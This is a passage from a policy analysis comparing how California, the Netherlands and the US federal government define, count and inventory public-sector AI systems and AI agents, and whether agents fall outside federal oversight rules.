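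A better objection to broad definitions is the amount of work they create. Nearly every modern government decision passes through software, and an agency that had to document every form, formula and database would have little time for the systems that matter. Britain and Canada avoid this by adding tests of a system's effect. But those tests bring back the argument about influence, since officials must decide whether a tool "meaningfully assists" a decision. A functional definition therefore replaces some disputes about what AI is with disputes about what the software contributes.

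Technique-based definitions can also exclude systems as they age. The Commission suggests that long use can indicate basic data processing, which, taken literally, would remove systems from the definition as they became familiar. Yet a fraud model is no less worth examining after twenty years of use. On the other hand, a technical test can be easier to apply. A supplier should be able to say whether a program contains a learned model, while two reasonable officials may never agree about "significant influence".

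Some definitions instead compare software with people, as Section 238(g) does several times. Krafft and colleagues argue in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020) that such comparisons fit hypothetical future machines better than the technology already in use. They surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents, and found that researchers preferred definitions based on technical functions, while policymakers tended to refer to human thinking or behaviour.

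In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), Schuett rejects "AI" as a legal category. He proposes that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce and name the main sources of those risks. A source may be a technique such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physical interaction with the world. A law could then name the ability to stop payments or send letters without settling whether the software is intelligent. The drawback is that someone has to update the list of sources before the law covers a new danger.

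The US tax agency's experience supports defining AI systems by what they do, at least for the purpose of finding them. Officials there did not know that ID.me's identity checks used AI, so a question about AI did not reveal the service. But they did know that ID.me was checking taxpayers' identities. If the inventory had included a question about which software or suppliers helped decide who could use an online account, they could have answered it without knowing anything about the technology.

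An official asking that question would not have found software that works in the background and makes no decisions about members of the public. An agent with permission to change an agency's code or delete its records could do serious damage without handling a claim. It would be AI under the federal definition, and an official could find it by asking which programs contain a language model. The agency would probably not need to publish a record of it under the British policy.

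## What did other governments find when they counted their systems?

California's agencies have applied the state's definition of a high-risk automated decision system twice, reporting none the first time and six in use the second. The Netherlands has also counted its systems several times, through a public register, a survey by its national audit office and searches inside individual ministries. Repeated counts show what else changed when the number did, and whether the definition was a major reason for the change.

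### California's first count

California's Assembly Bill 302, signed in October 2023, gave the state's Department of Technology until September 2024 to compile a "comprehensive inventory" of high-risk systems that agencies were using, developing, buying or proposing. The department must also report to the legislature every year until 2029. For its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department emailed 204 agencies and received 198 replies. No agency reported a high-risk system.

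CalMatters (2025), a news organisation that covers state government, pointed out that two well-known tools made this hard to believe. The corrections department scores most prisoners on their risk of reoffending, and one program it uses is COMPAS, which critics say is racially biased. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used Thomson Reuters software to score claims for fraud. Over the Christmas and New Year holidays of 2020, the department paused payments to 1.1 million people after scoring their claims, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. Both departments had told the state that they used no high-risk automation.

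Agencies had to report only systems they had used within the past year, so the employment department's answer would have been correct if it had stopped using the software before then. It refused to tell CalMatters whether it had, saying the information could help criminals. The corrections department could not give the same explanation, because it had used COMPAS for years and state regulations require it to. Its officials could not have overlooked the software the way US tax officials overlooked the AI in ID.me's identity checks.

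The definition doesn't explain the count of zero either. AB 302 expressly covers scores that assist human decisions, including those about criminal justice. Deirdre Mulligan, a law and technology scholar at Berkeley who helped develop AI policy for the Biden administration, told CalMatters that the result was surprising for that reason. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* had also given agencies examples, such as a system whose recommendations employees rely on to approve or deny benefits, and a statistical model that helps police identify suspects.

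But the same guidance told agencies to consult their own lawyers if they needed help interpreting the law. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that interpretation was up to the agencies and that his department knew only what they reported. The department might know that an agency had a contract for a tool, he said, but not whether or how the agency used it.

Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown, later asked the state for the data behind the report. In their CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they say they received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency. They saw no evidence that the technology department had inquired further. They also note that the law provides no way to verify an agency's answer and no penalty for a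 wrong one.

CalMatters also cited three analyses by legislative staff as a reason to doubt the first count. They estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, which would make little sense if the state had no such systems. However, the estimates concerned a different bill, and Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. The two tools already in use are better evidence that the first count was wrong.

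### California's second count

In June 2026 the state published the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), which lists eight systems from four agencies:

| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs to guide their rehabilitation plans | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts arrest for a felony within three years of release | In use |
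| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends sanctions for parole violations and whether to end parole | In use |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin's AI detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use |
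| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control | Judges whether packaging might appeal to children | In development |
| Customised GPT | California State University | Identified job applicants who met minimum qualifications | Discontinued |

The department surveyed 182 agencies in the second count, down from 204 in the first, because it now treated the state university's campuses and head office as one agency instead of 24.

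The legal definition was the same in both years. Agencies had already used some of the six systems for several years, and COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), a public broadcaster's reprint of a CalMatters story. Since neither new wording nor a wave of new software explains the increase, some agencies must have changed how they read the definition.

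The technology department attributed the higher number to closer scrutiny, including meetings with agencies. Its description of its method only partly supports this. Staff checked the submissions in which agencies had called a system high-risk, then met those agencies to confirm their answers. The department describes no similar check on agencies that answered "no". Such interviews can lead to systems being removed from the list, but they cannot reveal a system that an agency never mentioned. The department did let agencies submit additional systems after the deadline, and the bad publicity over the first count may have made some agencies more careful. However, the department does not explain why the four agencies changed their answers.

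Six other agencies withdrew seven systems after deciding that the systems did not meet the definition, and the technology department agreed. Most of these withdrawals look sensible, including those of a cybersecurity service, two tools for road research, and a museum's camera system with its automated features switched off. The rehabilitation department's case is less clear. It withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" because, it said, the system only compiles data. AB 302 excludes compilations of data but covers data analytics, and the system's name suggests analytics.

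A health agency withdrew its funding portal from the list, partly because the portal does not use machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". The agency also said that the portal did not materially affect any individual. If the portal determines eligibility by fixed rules, this is one case where the definition itself, rather than an agency's reading of it, kept a decision-making system off the list. Canada's directive might have covered the portal.

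In its interviews, the technology department also asked whether agencies used a system's output for an immediate decision or as part of a broader review. AB 302 covers both uses, because it applies to any output that assists a decision. If the department had excluded systems used only as part of a broader review, it could have removed much of the list. The employment department says that people review all the output of its fraud software, and the corrections department trains its staff never to use a COMPAS score as the sole factor, but both systems stayed in the inventory. A US federal agency with similar tools might have argued that their output was not a principal basis for any decision.

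### What California's list still leaves out

The six systems are a minimum. Copeland and Glaberson name two more that the state did not report. One is an assessment system that they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other predicts the "risk" of people covered by Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The technology department surveyed the departments that run these programmes. The commentary does not explain how either system works in enough detail to settle whether it meets the definition, but health care is one of the areas AB 302 names.

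The technology department's reading of the law may also be too narrow. AB 302 refers to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, "including" those about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. The department wrote in its 2026 report that these six areas do not include others, such as tax. But "including" normally introduces examples, and the department accepted systems for unemployment insurance and cannabis licensing, which are also outside the six. A tax official who followed the department's statement could leave out a model that selects people for audit.

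The law exempts some bodies, including the courts, the legislature and the University of California. Most of the state's roughly 60 courts have adopted policies on generative AI, and courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to Stocktonia (2026), a local news site. Local governments and school districts are also exempt, although San Francisco and San Jose have recently published inventories. CalMatters also named the state's health insurance marketplace, Covered California, as exempt, but the technology department lists it among the agencies it surveyed in both years.

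KPBS's story notes that the report omits Poppy, an AI assistant that state employees use to draft documents and research policy. The omission is probably consistent with the law, because a drafting assistant does not usually issue a score or recommendation about somebody. But employees can also build their own AI tools with Poppy, and some of those tools could be high-risk. One California State University campus turned a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system, since discontinued, by customising it to review job applications. The state's chief information officers answer the survey once a year, and they may not know what an employee in another office has built.

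California has a second inventory, of high-risk generative AI, which Newsom ordered in late 2023. It uses a different definition of high risk, so agencies may have to report the same system separately for each list. When CalMatters asked for a copy, the technology department refused, calling disclosure an unnecessary security risk.

Copeland and Glaberson argue more broadly that transparency laws start by conceding that agencies may use such systems, and then entrench those systems by building a bureaucracy around them. They compare California's experience with a New York law that requires the city's police to disclose their surveillance technology. The police department's inspector general and outside groups have shown that the department exploits loopholes and describes its capabilities vaguely.

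The second report is some evidence against this view. Prisoners can learn from it that the highest score on the state's risk assessment rules out two programmes for serving time in the community, and that the corrections department can't change a score its software has calculated. Anyone who disputes a score has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. Students can learn that the state university knows of research in which AI detectors wrongly flagged people writing in a second language. The employment department had refused, for security reasons, even to confirm that it used its fraud software, but it has now described how the software sorts claims into high, medium and low risk. None of this forces an agency to change anything, as Copeland and Glaberson would point out, but it gives people something specific to challenge.

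### The Dutch survey and the public register

The Dutch government opened its public register of algorithms in early 2022, after a scandal over childcare benefits. Algorithms had a central role in identifying supposed fraudsters, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The register covers algorithms of all kinds, including those that follow fixed rules. No statute requires public bodies to use it, but parliament has passed a series of motions urging ministries to register more algorithms, and the ministries have agreed to deadlines.

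In 2024 the Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, ran its own count and published it as *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. It asked 70 central government organisations to list their AI systems, including experiments from the previous five years. The auditors used the EU's definition of AI, which they interpreted as algorithms that learn from data, so they left out simple rule-based systems. They also excluded military and national security uses, and civil servants' use of chatbots through personal accounts.

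All 70 organisations replied, reporting 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these (5%) were in the public register. The register's definition of an algorithm is wider than the survey's, so it does not explain why the other 411 were missing.

The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in regular use. Another 167 were experiments, 141 had ended, and the status of five was unknown. If all 22 registered systems were among the 120 in use, the register covered 18% of those. That is still low, but the register was voluntary and filling slowly. The deadlines for registering the riskier systems were still more than a year away, so the low coverage is not evidence that the unregistered systems were breaking a rule.

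The survey may also have missed systems, because the auditors relied on what organisations told them and did not check whether the lists were correct or complete. Suppliers had provided 83 of the 287 systems in use or under trial. One organisation told the auditors that buying AI without knowing it was becoming a real possibility because so many products now contain some, a problem the US tax agency also had.

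The organisations surveyed rated 155 of their 287 systems as minimal risk under the EU's categories, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and did not know the category of the other 42. Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and each put theirs in a different category. All three ratings may be correct, because the EU's categories depend on what a system is for, and the organisations may have used theirs differently. But another organisation said it had provisionally rated its simpler AI as minimal risk and its advanced image and text processing as limited risk, and expected some ratings to change once it assessed the systems properly. It had based these ratings partly on how sophisticated the systems were, which is not the test in the law.

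A high risk rating brings strict duties, while a minimal rating brings none. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the audit office's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned that this gives organisations a reason to choose the lower rating. He called for some form of outside control because the government assesses its own risks. The auditors did not test any of the ratings, so they did not show how often organisations acted on this incentive.

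### How the Dutch register grew

The register has grown since the survey. It contained 675 algorithms at the start of 2025 and 1,000 by September, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). These totals include entries from municipalities and other public bodies as well as central government.

*Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025*, the government's annual report on its operations, counts the ministries' high-risk AI systems and their "impactful" algorithms, which have direct legal consequences for citizens. It gives 8 high-risk systems and 160 impactful algorithms for 2025, compared with 4 and 89 for 2024. It is unclear whether the 2025 figures are totals or additions, because the algorithms are described as added that year in the text but as registered in the table. The text also calls the change in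 impactful algorithms almost a doubling, which fits better if 160 is the total.

Ministries did this without a new legal duty or a penalty. They had promised to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025, and in the summer of 2025 they sent parliament plans for registering their impactful algorithms. The interior ministry began publishing each ministry's progress. Some organisations also assigned staff to the work. RVO, the agency that supports Dutch businesses, had four algorithms in the register before it set up a task force. In 2025, the economic affairs ministry told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the task force had identified 38 algorithms in operation and published nine of them. The other 29 were not necessarily overdue, since high-risk and impactful algorithms had priority.

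The tax administration had identified 84 impactful algorithms by June 2025, nearly as many as all the ministries together had registered for 2024. It had dealt with 39 of these, grouping some of them to produce 35 published entries, according to the Ministerie van Financiën, the finance ministry. The administration knew about the other 45 and had a schedule for publishing them, so they were missing because of a backlog rather than a narrow definition or ignorance of its own software.

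According to the annual report, every ministry has finished registering its high-risk AI. But each ministry decides which of its own systems are high-risk, so one that rates a system as limited risk can leave it unregistered and still truthfully report that it has finished.

The eight high-risk systems are not directly comparable with the 30 in the 2024 survey, because the survey also covered experiments, some of which may have ended, and independent public bodies. The education ministry, the Ministerie van OCW (2025), told parliament that some independent bodies in its field use or are developing high-risk AI or impactful algorithms, but that these bodies are not under its authority and must register the systems themselves. Struycken, the state secretary for justice, likewise left independent regulators out of the justice ministry's count. Some of the high-risk systems missing from the eight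 may therefore belong to bodies that no ministry counts.

The interior ministry has asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the register is complete and its risk ratings are correct. The May 2026 annual report mentions the audit but gives no results. In September 2025, the ministry decided not to make registration compulsory for the time being. It chose instead to develop standards that auditors can check against, with each public body answering to its own elected council or board. California, by contrast, imposed a legal duty with little checking, and its first count found no systems.

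### Comparing the counts

The totals cannot be ranked, because each government counted something different:

| Count | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, first report | High-risk automated decision systems | 0 |
| California, second report | High-risk automated decision systems | 6 in use, 8 in all |
| Dutch audit office, 2024 | AI systems that learn from data, including past experiments | 433, with 120 in use |
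| Dutch register, September 2025 | Algorithms, including fixed rules, at all levels of government | 1,000 |
| Dutch ministries, 2025 | High-risk AI systems and impactful algorithms | 8 and 160 |
| US federal inventory, 2025 | Use cases of AI, whatever their risk | 3,611 |

The 84 impactful algorithms at the Dutch tax administration can include fixed rules for calculating what somebody owes, which California would probably not count. Comparing that figure with California's six systems therefore does not show that one Dutch agency automates more decisions than the whole of California. The American total of 3,611 counts uses rather than systems and includes projects still in development, so it does not mean that the US government has about 30 times as much AI as the Dutch government had in 2024.

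Comparisons within one government are safer. California's two reports used the same definition and unit, so the rise from zero to six is good evidence that the first count was wrong. The Dutch tax administration's 84 algorithms and 35 published entries also come from one organisation, but the two numbers aren't exactly comparable because algorithms are grouped.

A researcher could compare governments by asking each one what software it uses for the same task. Unemployment insurance would be a good choice. California lists one system in this area, the fraud software. The Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits told the auditors that it used ten AI systems. One predicts which claimants are likely to have no income when their benefits run out, so that the agency can offer them extra help.

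## How is an AI agent defined, and how many do agencies report?

None of these counts separates AI agents from other software. The 2025 US federal inventory could in principle, because agencies must state what type of AI each use involves, and "agentic AI" is one of the options. The Justice Department chose that option for four of its 315 entries. OMB's published instructions don't define the term, so it is hard to know what the four have in common.

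### What makes software an agent

GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short briefing for policymakers on AI agents, says there is no universally agreed definition of an agent. GAO describes agentic AI as building on generative AI, which produces text or images. An agent can also make and adjust a plan when a user sets a goal without clearly defining the actions needed to reach it. In GAO's example, a generative customer-service system can answer a question about an order, while an agent could work with other software to process a return.

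GAO's explanation of how agents work is much broader. Agents collect data from their surroundings, evaluate it using algorithms, models and rules, and then act. GAO's examples include self-driving cars, but a thermostat does much the same thing, and neither needs a generative model. GAO deals with this by treating agency as a matter of degree, with some properties making a system "more agentic". That is reasonable in a briefing, but an official filling in a form has to decide whether a tool is an agent.

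Without an official definition, officials may rely on descriptions from elsewhere. Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) describes autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and act across software with minimal human oversight. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* requires only that the AI perform specific tasks with little or no human intervention. *Agentic Government*, by Salesforce, which sells agents, describes "autonomous digital workers" that reason and take action. DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, part of an unofficial guide to the Homeland Security inventory, emphasises autonomous actions in the real world.

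The table compares these descriptions, along with the mention of software agents in Section 238(g), on four properties:

| Description | Works independently | Plans several steps | Uses other software | Changes things outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238(g) | Not mentioned | Planning, among other abilities | Not mentioned | "Acting", with no further detail |
| GAO | Yes | Yes, and adjusts its plans | Yes, in the example of a return | Yes, in the same example |
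| Government Executive | Yes | Implied by "complex goals" | Yes | Yes |
| FedScoop | Yes, or nearly | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required |
| Salesforce | Yes | Reasons, but planning not mentioned | Not mentioned | Takes action |
| DHS AI Explorer | Yes, with limited oversight | Not mentioned | Given as an example | Yes |

These differences affect which tools count as agents. FedScoop's description could include a robotic process automation script that copies claims overnight without human help. GAO's would exclude the script because it can't make or adjust a plan. A research tool that plans a long series of searches and writes a report would meet GAO's planning requirement, even if it couldn't change any records.

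Defining an AI agent by its independence is awkward because independence depends on the agency's rules as well as the software. Government Executive reported on a survey in which 79% of respondents said their agencies required human approval for every action AI performed with national security, critical infrastructure or emergency response data. If the definition requires "minimal human oversight", a system under that rule wouldn't count as an agent until the agency dropped the approvals, even if its model, plans and access to other software stayed the same throughout.

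The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually provide clearer definitions. In February 2026 it launched an AI agent standards initiative within its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The trade magazine FedTech (2026) reports that the initiative is meant to make agents more secure and able to work with one another, partly through open-source protocols. Such standards could improve agents considerably without establishing which tools an agency should count as agents. In May, FedScoop's *ICE work with AI agents is minimal, CIO says* (2026) reported that agencies still had no framework specific to agents.

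Suppliers use the word "agent" more loosely. In a brochure for federal agencies, the technology company CGI (2025) lists a "Permit Application Summarizer" and a "Homelessness Risk Predictor" among its example agents. The names describe a summary and a prediction, though either tool might be part of a larger system that plans and acts. An official who copied the supplier's label into the inventory would report an agent, while another official would report the same tool as a language model or a statistical model.

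### The agentic tag in the 2025 inventory

Agencies record the type of AI in a field called "AI Classification". Each entry appears to get only one type, because OMB marks this field as multiple choice but lets agencies select every answer that applies in some other fields, such as the demographic variables a model uses. OMB's published guidance does not list the options, but the Justice Department's inventory includes at least three: agentic AI, generative AI, and classical or predictive machine learning.

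These options overlap because "generative" describes what a model produces and "agentic" describes how the whole system behaves. If a language model searches an agency's files, drafts a reply to a records request and sends it, an official could truthfully choose either. Two agencies could therefore tag the same product differently, even if their officials understand it equally well.

The Justice Department listed four agentic entries in 2025, or 1.3% of its inventory, and none in 2024, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. (FedScoop counted 315 entries in the department's 2025 inventory, while OMB's combined file has 314.) The Department of Health and Human Services listed several agentic uses, which FedScoop called a small portion of the department's inventory without giving a number. Across the government, agencies described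 only a handful of uses as AI agents in 2024.

There appears to be no reliable published government-wide total for AI agents. The online register *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* divides the 3,611 entries by agency, topic and stage, but not by type of AI. A researcher could count the agentic tags in OMB's file, but the entries described in the press suggest that the total would be hard to interpret.

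### Entries that fit their tags badly

One of the Justice Department's four agentic entries is PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It predicts the risk that people in federal prison will reoffend. Nothing in FedScoop's account of the entry suggests that PATTERN plans a series of steps or operates other software. It seems to be a risk score, more like California's COMPAS, though it may have an agentic function that the entry doesn't describe.

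Another prison tool, BRAVO Classification, seems closer to taking an action. FedScoop reports that the Bureau of Prisons uses it to predict misconduct by new inmates and assign security levels accordingly, but does not give the tool's tag. Even if the software assigns the levels itself, it might be applying a fixed table to a prediction. In that case it would affect inmates without being an agent in GAO's sense.

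Offices within Health and Human Services use the agentic label in very different ways. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is piloting Deep Research, an OpenAI tool, to work through large amounts of material and write reports. Its entry cites an internal study in which 94% of prompts produced successful, high-quality reports, most of them within 30 minutes. The tool does agentic work when it plans the research, but it produces a document for someone to read.

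Two other entries were still in pre-deployment. One is an agent for Freedom of Information Act responses at the Health Resources and Services Administration. It could do anything from finding documents to sending them out, tasks that would carry very different risks. The other handles questions from National Institutes of Health staff about ethics policies and sounds like a chatbot.

Some tools that seem to act may carry a tag other than "agentic". The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a high-impact entry called "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement". Government Executive mentioned the entry but didn't give its classification. If the enforcement includes cutting a suspicious device off the network, the software can interrupt someone's work without human approval. But a learned model could detect the anomaly while a fixed rule triggers the enforcement, so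 the department could reasonably tag the tool "predictive machine learning". Readers therefore can't rely on the agentic tag to find all the AI that takes action.

The term "agent" may also include AI that only gives advice. FedScoop calls NASA an early adopter of agents because NASA uses them to prepare recommendations on whether a mission is ready to fly safely. The agent does not launch anything, but people's lives could depend on its recommendation.

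### Why the tag is a poor measure

OMB's safeguard questions depend on whether a system is labeled high-impact, not on its type of AI, so the agentic tag has little effect. An agency cannot avoid a safeguard by tagging an agent as generative AI, and therefore has little reason to disguise it. But a wrong tag also creates no missing test or assessment that an auditor might notice. Officials can wrongly apply or omit the tag, so the Justice Department's list could contain more or fewer agents than the four entries tagged as agentic.

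Blank answers are another problem. The stage counts in the online register add up to 3,273, which leaves 338 entries, or about 9%, with no stage. FedScoop also found that agencies gave no topic for a significant portion of uses. If they also left the AI classification blank, a count of agentic tags would leave out any agents among those entries.

Other agents may have no individual entry to tag, because agencies can certify 20 common uses of AI by category. These include generating code, booking accommodation and managing security controls, any of which an agent could do. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the commercial product and an approximate number of licences or users for each common use, but has no column for the type of AI. Health and Human Services reported on a similar list that it had "xAI gov", a product from Elon Musk's AI company,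 for scheduling and managing social media posts. A reader can't tell whether the product suggests a posting time or publishes the posts itself.

The count also goes out of date quickly. According to FedScoop, the FBI listed 50 AI uses in the inventory published in January 2026 but had 139 approved uses by August. The new uses will appear in the next annual inventory, but the bureau gave no details about them, so it is unclear how many are agents. In December 2025, the month agencies had to submit their inventories, the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described an agentic AI deployment at the Food and Drug Administration, part of Health and Human Services, as the first of many steps to come.

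Auditors can count a type of AI without relying on a tag. GAO reviewed the inventories of 11 agencies and found 32 generative AI uses in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Doing the same for agents would be harder. An auditor can reasonably guess that a tool described as drafting letters uses generative AI, but can't tell from "helps with records requests" whether a tool can open files, choose its next step or send a reply. OMB requires agencies to describe each system's outputs, but an agency could answer "draft letters" without listing the accounts and databases the software can use.

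### What surveys of agencies found

Surveys suggest that agents are much more common than the tags indicate. Companies that sell AI products commissioned or published the best-known surveys. Market Connections, a research firm, carried out one for the software company ServiceNow, and Government Executive, which has the same parent company as Market Connections, reported it. Salesforce published a study by the research firm IDC but does not say who paid for it. Google Cloud commissioned a third survey from National Research Group.

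| Survey | Respondents | Commissioned or published by | Use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Connections, March 2026 | More than 200 government technology executives | Commissioned by ServiceNow | 15% implementing agents or finished doing so; 53% exploring them or planning pilots |
| IDC, March 2026 | 118 federal, state and local leaders | Published by Salesforce | 82% had adopted agents |
| National Research Group | 251 senior public-sector leaders | Commissioned by Google Cloud | 55% using agents; 42% had deployed more than ten |

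Much of the difference between 15% and 82% probably comes from what the researchers counted as adoption. beSpacific's *Over 80% of US government agencies already use AI agents*, which quotes a ZDNET article, cites IDC's finding that few agencies had moved beyond pilots, so an agency with one small trial may be among the 82%. Government Executive's figures leave out about a quarter of the respondents. Some of them may have been running pilots, in which case more than 15% of the agencies surveyed were already using agents in some form.

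The surveys also covered different governments. IDC combined federal departments with states and cities. Route Fifty's *Most government leaders say they outpace private sector on AI adoption* (2026), a news report on the IDC study, gives the example of Kyle, Texas, where "Agent Kyle" helps with customer service calls to the city. A city with an AI agent on one service line can call itself an adopter, but that isn't evidence of adoption in federal departments. IDC's sample is also small. Salesforce's description of the method doesn't state whether the 118 people were chosen at random, and even if they were, the margin of error on the 82% would be about seven percentage points either way.

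Surveys count organisations, while the inventory counts uses, so high adoption and few entries tagged as agents can both be correct. If each of the 41 agencies with individual entries in 2025 had one agent, a survey of those agencies would find 100% adoption, but agents would make up only about 1% of the 3,611 entries. A survey would count the Justice Department as an adopter if even one of its four agentic entries was a real agent in use.

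Google Cloud's figures are harder to explain by the difference in units. If 42% of public-sector organisations have more than ten agents, a department as large as Justice might be expected to report more than four. The leaders surveyed may have counted every assistant that a supplier calls an agent, or the Justice Department may have tagged some of its agents as generative AI. The department may also use fewer agents than the organisations in Google Cloud's sample.

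The same surveys give inconsistent figures on how agencies control agents. In the ServiceNow survey, only 8% of respondents said their agencies had a defined framework for responding to incidents, yet 78% said they had structured reviews after incidents. Both could be true if many agencies review failures but have no plan for handling them as they happen, or if the two questions went to different groups. In the same survey, 78% said their agencies required formal human approval before high-risk actions involving data such as benefits claims. In Workday's *New Research*, only 32% of federal leaders required formal human review of AI outputs before action. Workday's question seems to have covered AI outputs in general, which may explain the lower figure.

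Workday's results probably come from the Market Connections survey in Nextgov/FCW's *From Experimentation to Execution* (2026). Workday sponsored that June survey of 200 federal technology managers. Each sponsor recommended a product for the problems its survey found. ServiceNow's federal technology chief suggested an "AI control tower" to apply policies and enforce controls, and Workday promoted software with built-in governance. Agencies may well need better controls, but these companies benefit if officials believe that agents are spreading quickly and that existing controls are inadequate.

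Some federal officials have described more modest use. In May 2026, Dustin Goetz, the chief information officer of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, said his agency was "not using a lot of those features" and did not plan to. The State Department was still exploring agents and testing whether they could sort through malware in isolated environments. Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said her colleagues got excited about agents and then came "back to reality", partly because suppliers were not transparent enough about their tools.

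These remarks are not a systematic count, and an official may have reasons to sound cautious in public. But Goetz's word "features" points to a practical difficulty with any count. An agency may already have licensed software that can act as an agent, and whether it does can depend on a setting that someone changes after the inventory is finished.

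## Do AI agents escape US federal oversight?

To find out whether agents escape the rules, it is better to apply the rules to one agent than to count agentic tags, which can't answer the question. Suppose a benefits agency has an agent that reads each new claim, searches government records for evidence, writes to the claimant for missing papers, and drafts a decision for an official to sign. This is a harder case than an agent that stops payments by itself, because the official makes the final decision.

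The agent could escape oversight if it is left off the public list, if it falls outside the safeguards for high-impact AI, or both. The agent is hypothetical, so any conclusion about it is an inference from OMB's wording. The closest documented parallel is at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which uses machine learning to fill in parts of draft memos about veterans' exposure to toxic chemicals. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026) reports that a memo could take staff 30 to 60 minutes to complete by hand. Like the hypothetical agent, the tool produces drafts for people to use in deciding claims, but it may not be an agent itself, because filling in a memo doesn't require software to plan its own steps.

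### Is the agent AI?

The agent is AI under the federal definition, which names software agents and covers systems with or without human oversight. An official today might still prefer to call it "workflow automation" or "decision support" to avoid extra process. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (2024), a study of benefits decisions, pointed out that using AI in government services triggered much more process under the draft of the Biden-era rules. The name does not always keep a tool from being counted as AI, since Nextgov/FCW includes Veterans Affairs' Automated Decision Support tool among the department's active AI uses.

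The agency would have a slightly better argument if the agent came as a feature of ordinary office software, because the statutory definition of "AI system" that OMB repeats in M-25-21 leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them. But the memorandum's requirements apply to "AI" that an agency develops, uses or acquires, not only to "AI systems", and agencies must also inventory embedded AI. It would also be hard to argue that software for deciding benefit claims is a common commercial product like a word processor.

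### Agents that run fixed scripts

The agency may have built its agent on top of existing scripts. One script copies a claimant's earnings from another database, and a second sends a standard letter asking for a birth certificate. A language model now reads the claim and chooses which script to run. Each script was robotic process automation when it ran by itself, so OMB's exclusion covered it.

An official could argue that the exclusion still covers the scripts, because M-25-21 applies only to the functions of a system that implement or rely on AI. The official might then list only the language model and describe it as a tool for sorting documents. Readers of the inventory would not learn that the software also searches records and writes to claimants.

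However, the scripts do rely on AI if the model decides when to run them, because no human-written rule then determines which claimants receive the letter. If the earnings script instead ran every night for every claim, it would be ordinary automation, even if a model later read the results.

Scripts written by AI are harder to classify. Suppose the agent writes a script for sorting claims, a programmer approves it, and the script then runs without any model. Its rules are fixed, but no person devised them. The agency could say that the programmer adopted the rules by approving them, while an auditor could reply that the exclusion covers only "human-defined rules". OMB's text does not settle this. These are all interpretations of the federal rules, not accounts of what agencies have done.

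### One use case or fifty?

The claims agent does one job, but agencies also give employees general-purpose agents. BioSpace's *FDA Rolls Out Agentic Models in Bid to 'Modernize' Regulatory Workflows* reports that the Food and Drug Administration introduced agentic tools after launching Elsa, a generative AI assistant. Employees could already use Elsa to summarise documents, compare drug labels, assess products' safety profiles and identify high-priority tasks. A mistake in a safety assessment could matter far more than a poorly written summary from the same assistant.

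Suppose employees at the benefits agency use a general-purpose agent for fifty tasks, including drafting decisions on claims. The agency might list the agent only once in its inventory, as a staff assistant. The official who wrote that entry may have done so before anyone used the agent on a claim, and may never learn of that use.

A single entry would be hard to defend because OMB's definition counts specific scenarios, such as drafting benefit decisions, and "helping staff" is too general to be one. M-25-21 gives some further support for listing the claims work separately. It tells agencies to consider the AI's specific output when deciding whether a use is high-impact, and to streamline approvals for closely related uses with "substantially similar risk profiles". By that reasoning, an agency could approve thirty kinds of routine letter together but should consider benefit decisions separately.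 The fifty tasks might then produce five or six entries. This is only an inference, because the advice concerns approvals and OMB has no equivalent rule for dividing up the inventory. GAO's dispute with the tax agency over merged entries shows that officials and auditors can disagree about how to do this.

Splitting an agent into too many inventory entries can also obscure what it does. If the agency listed the claims agent as a document reader, a search tool, a letter writer and a drafting assistant, each entry would seem fairly harmless. A reader would not learn that one piece of software decides what evidence to look for, gathers it and then proposes the outcome.

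### Office tasks that agencies report by category

Some of the office tasks that agencies can certify by category involve taking action, such as booking accommodation or managing help-desk tickets. The public loses little if an agent that only books hotel rooms has no individual inventory entry, but agents that generate code or manage security controls could be much more powerful.

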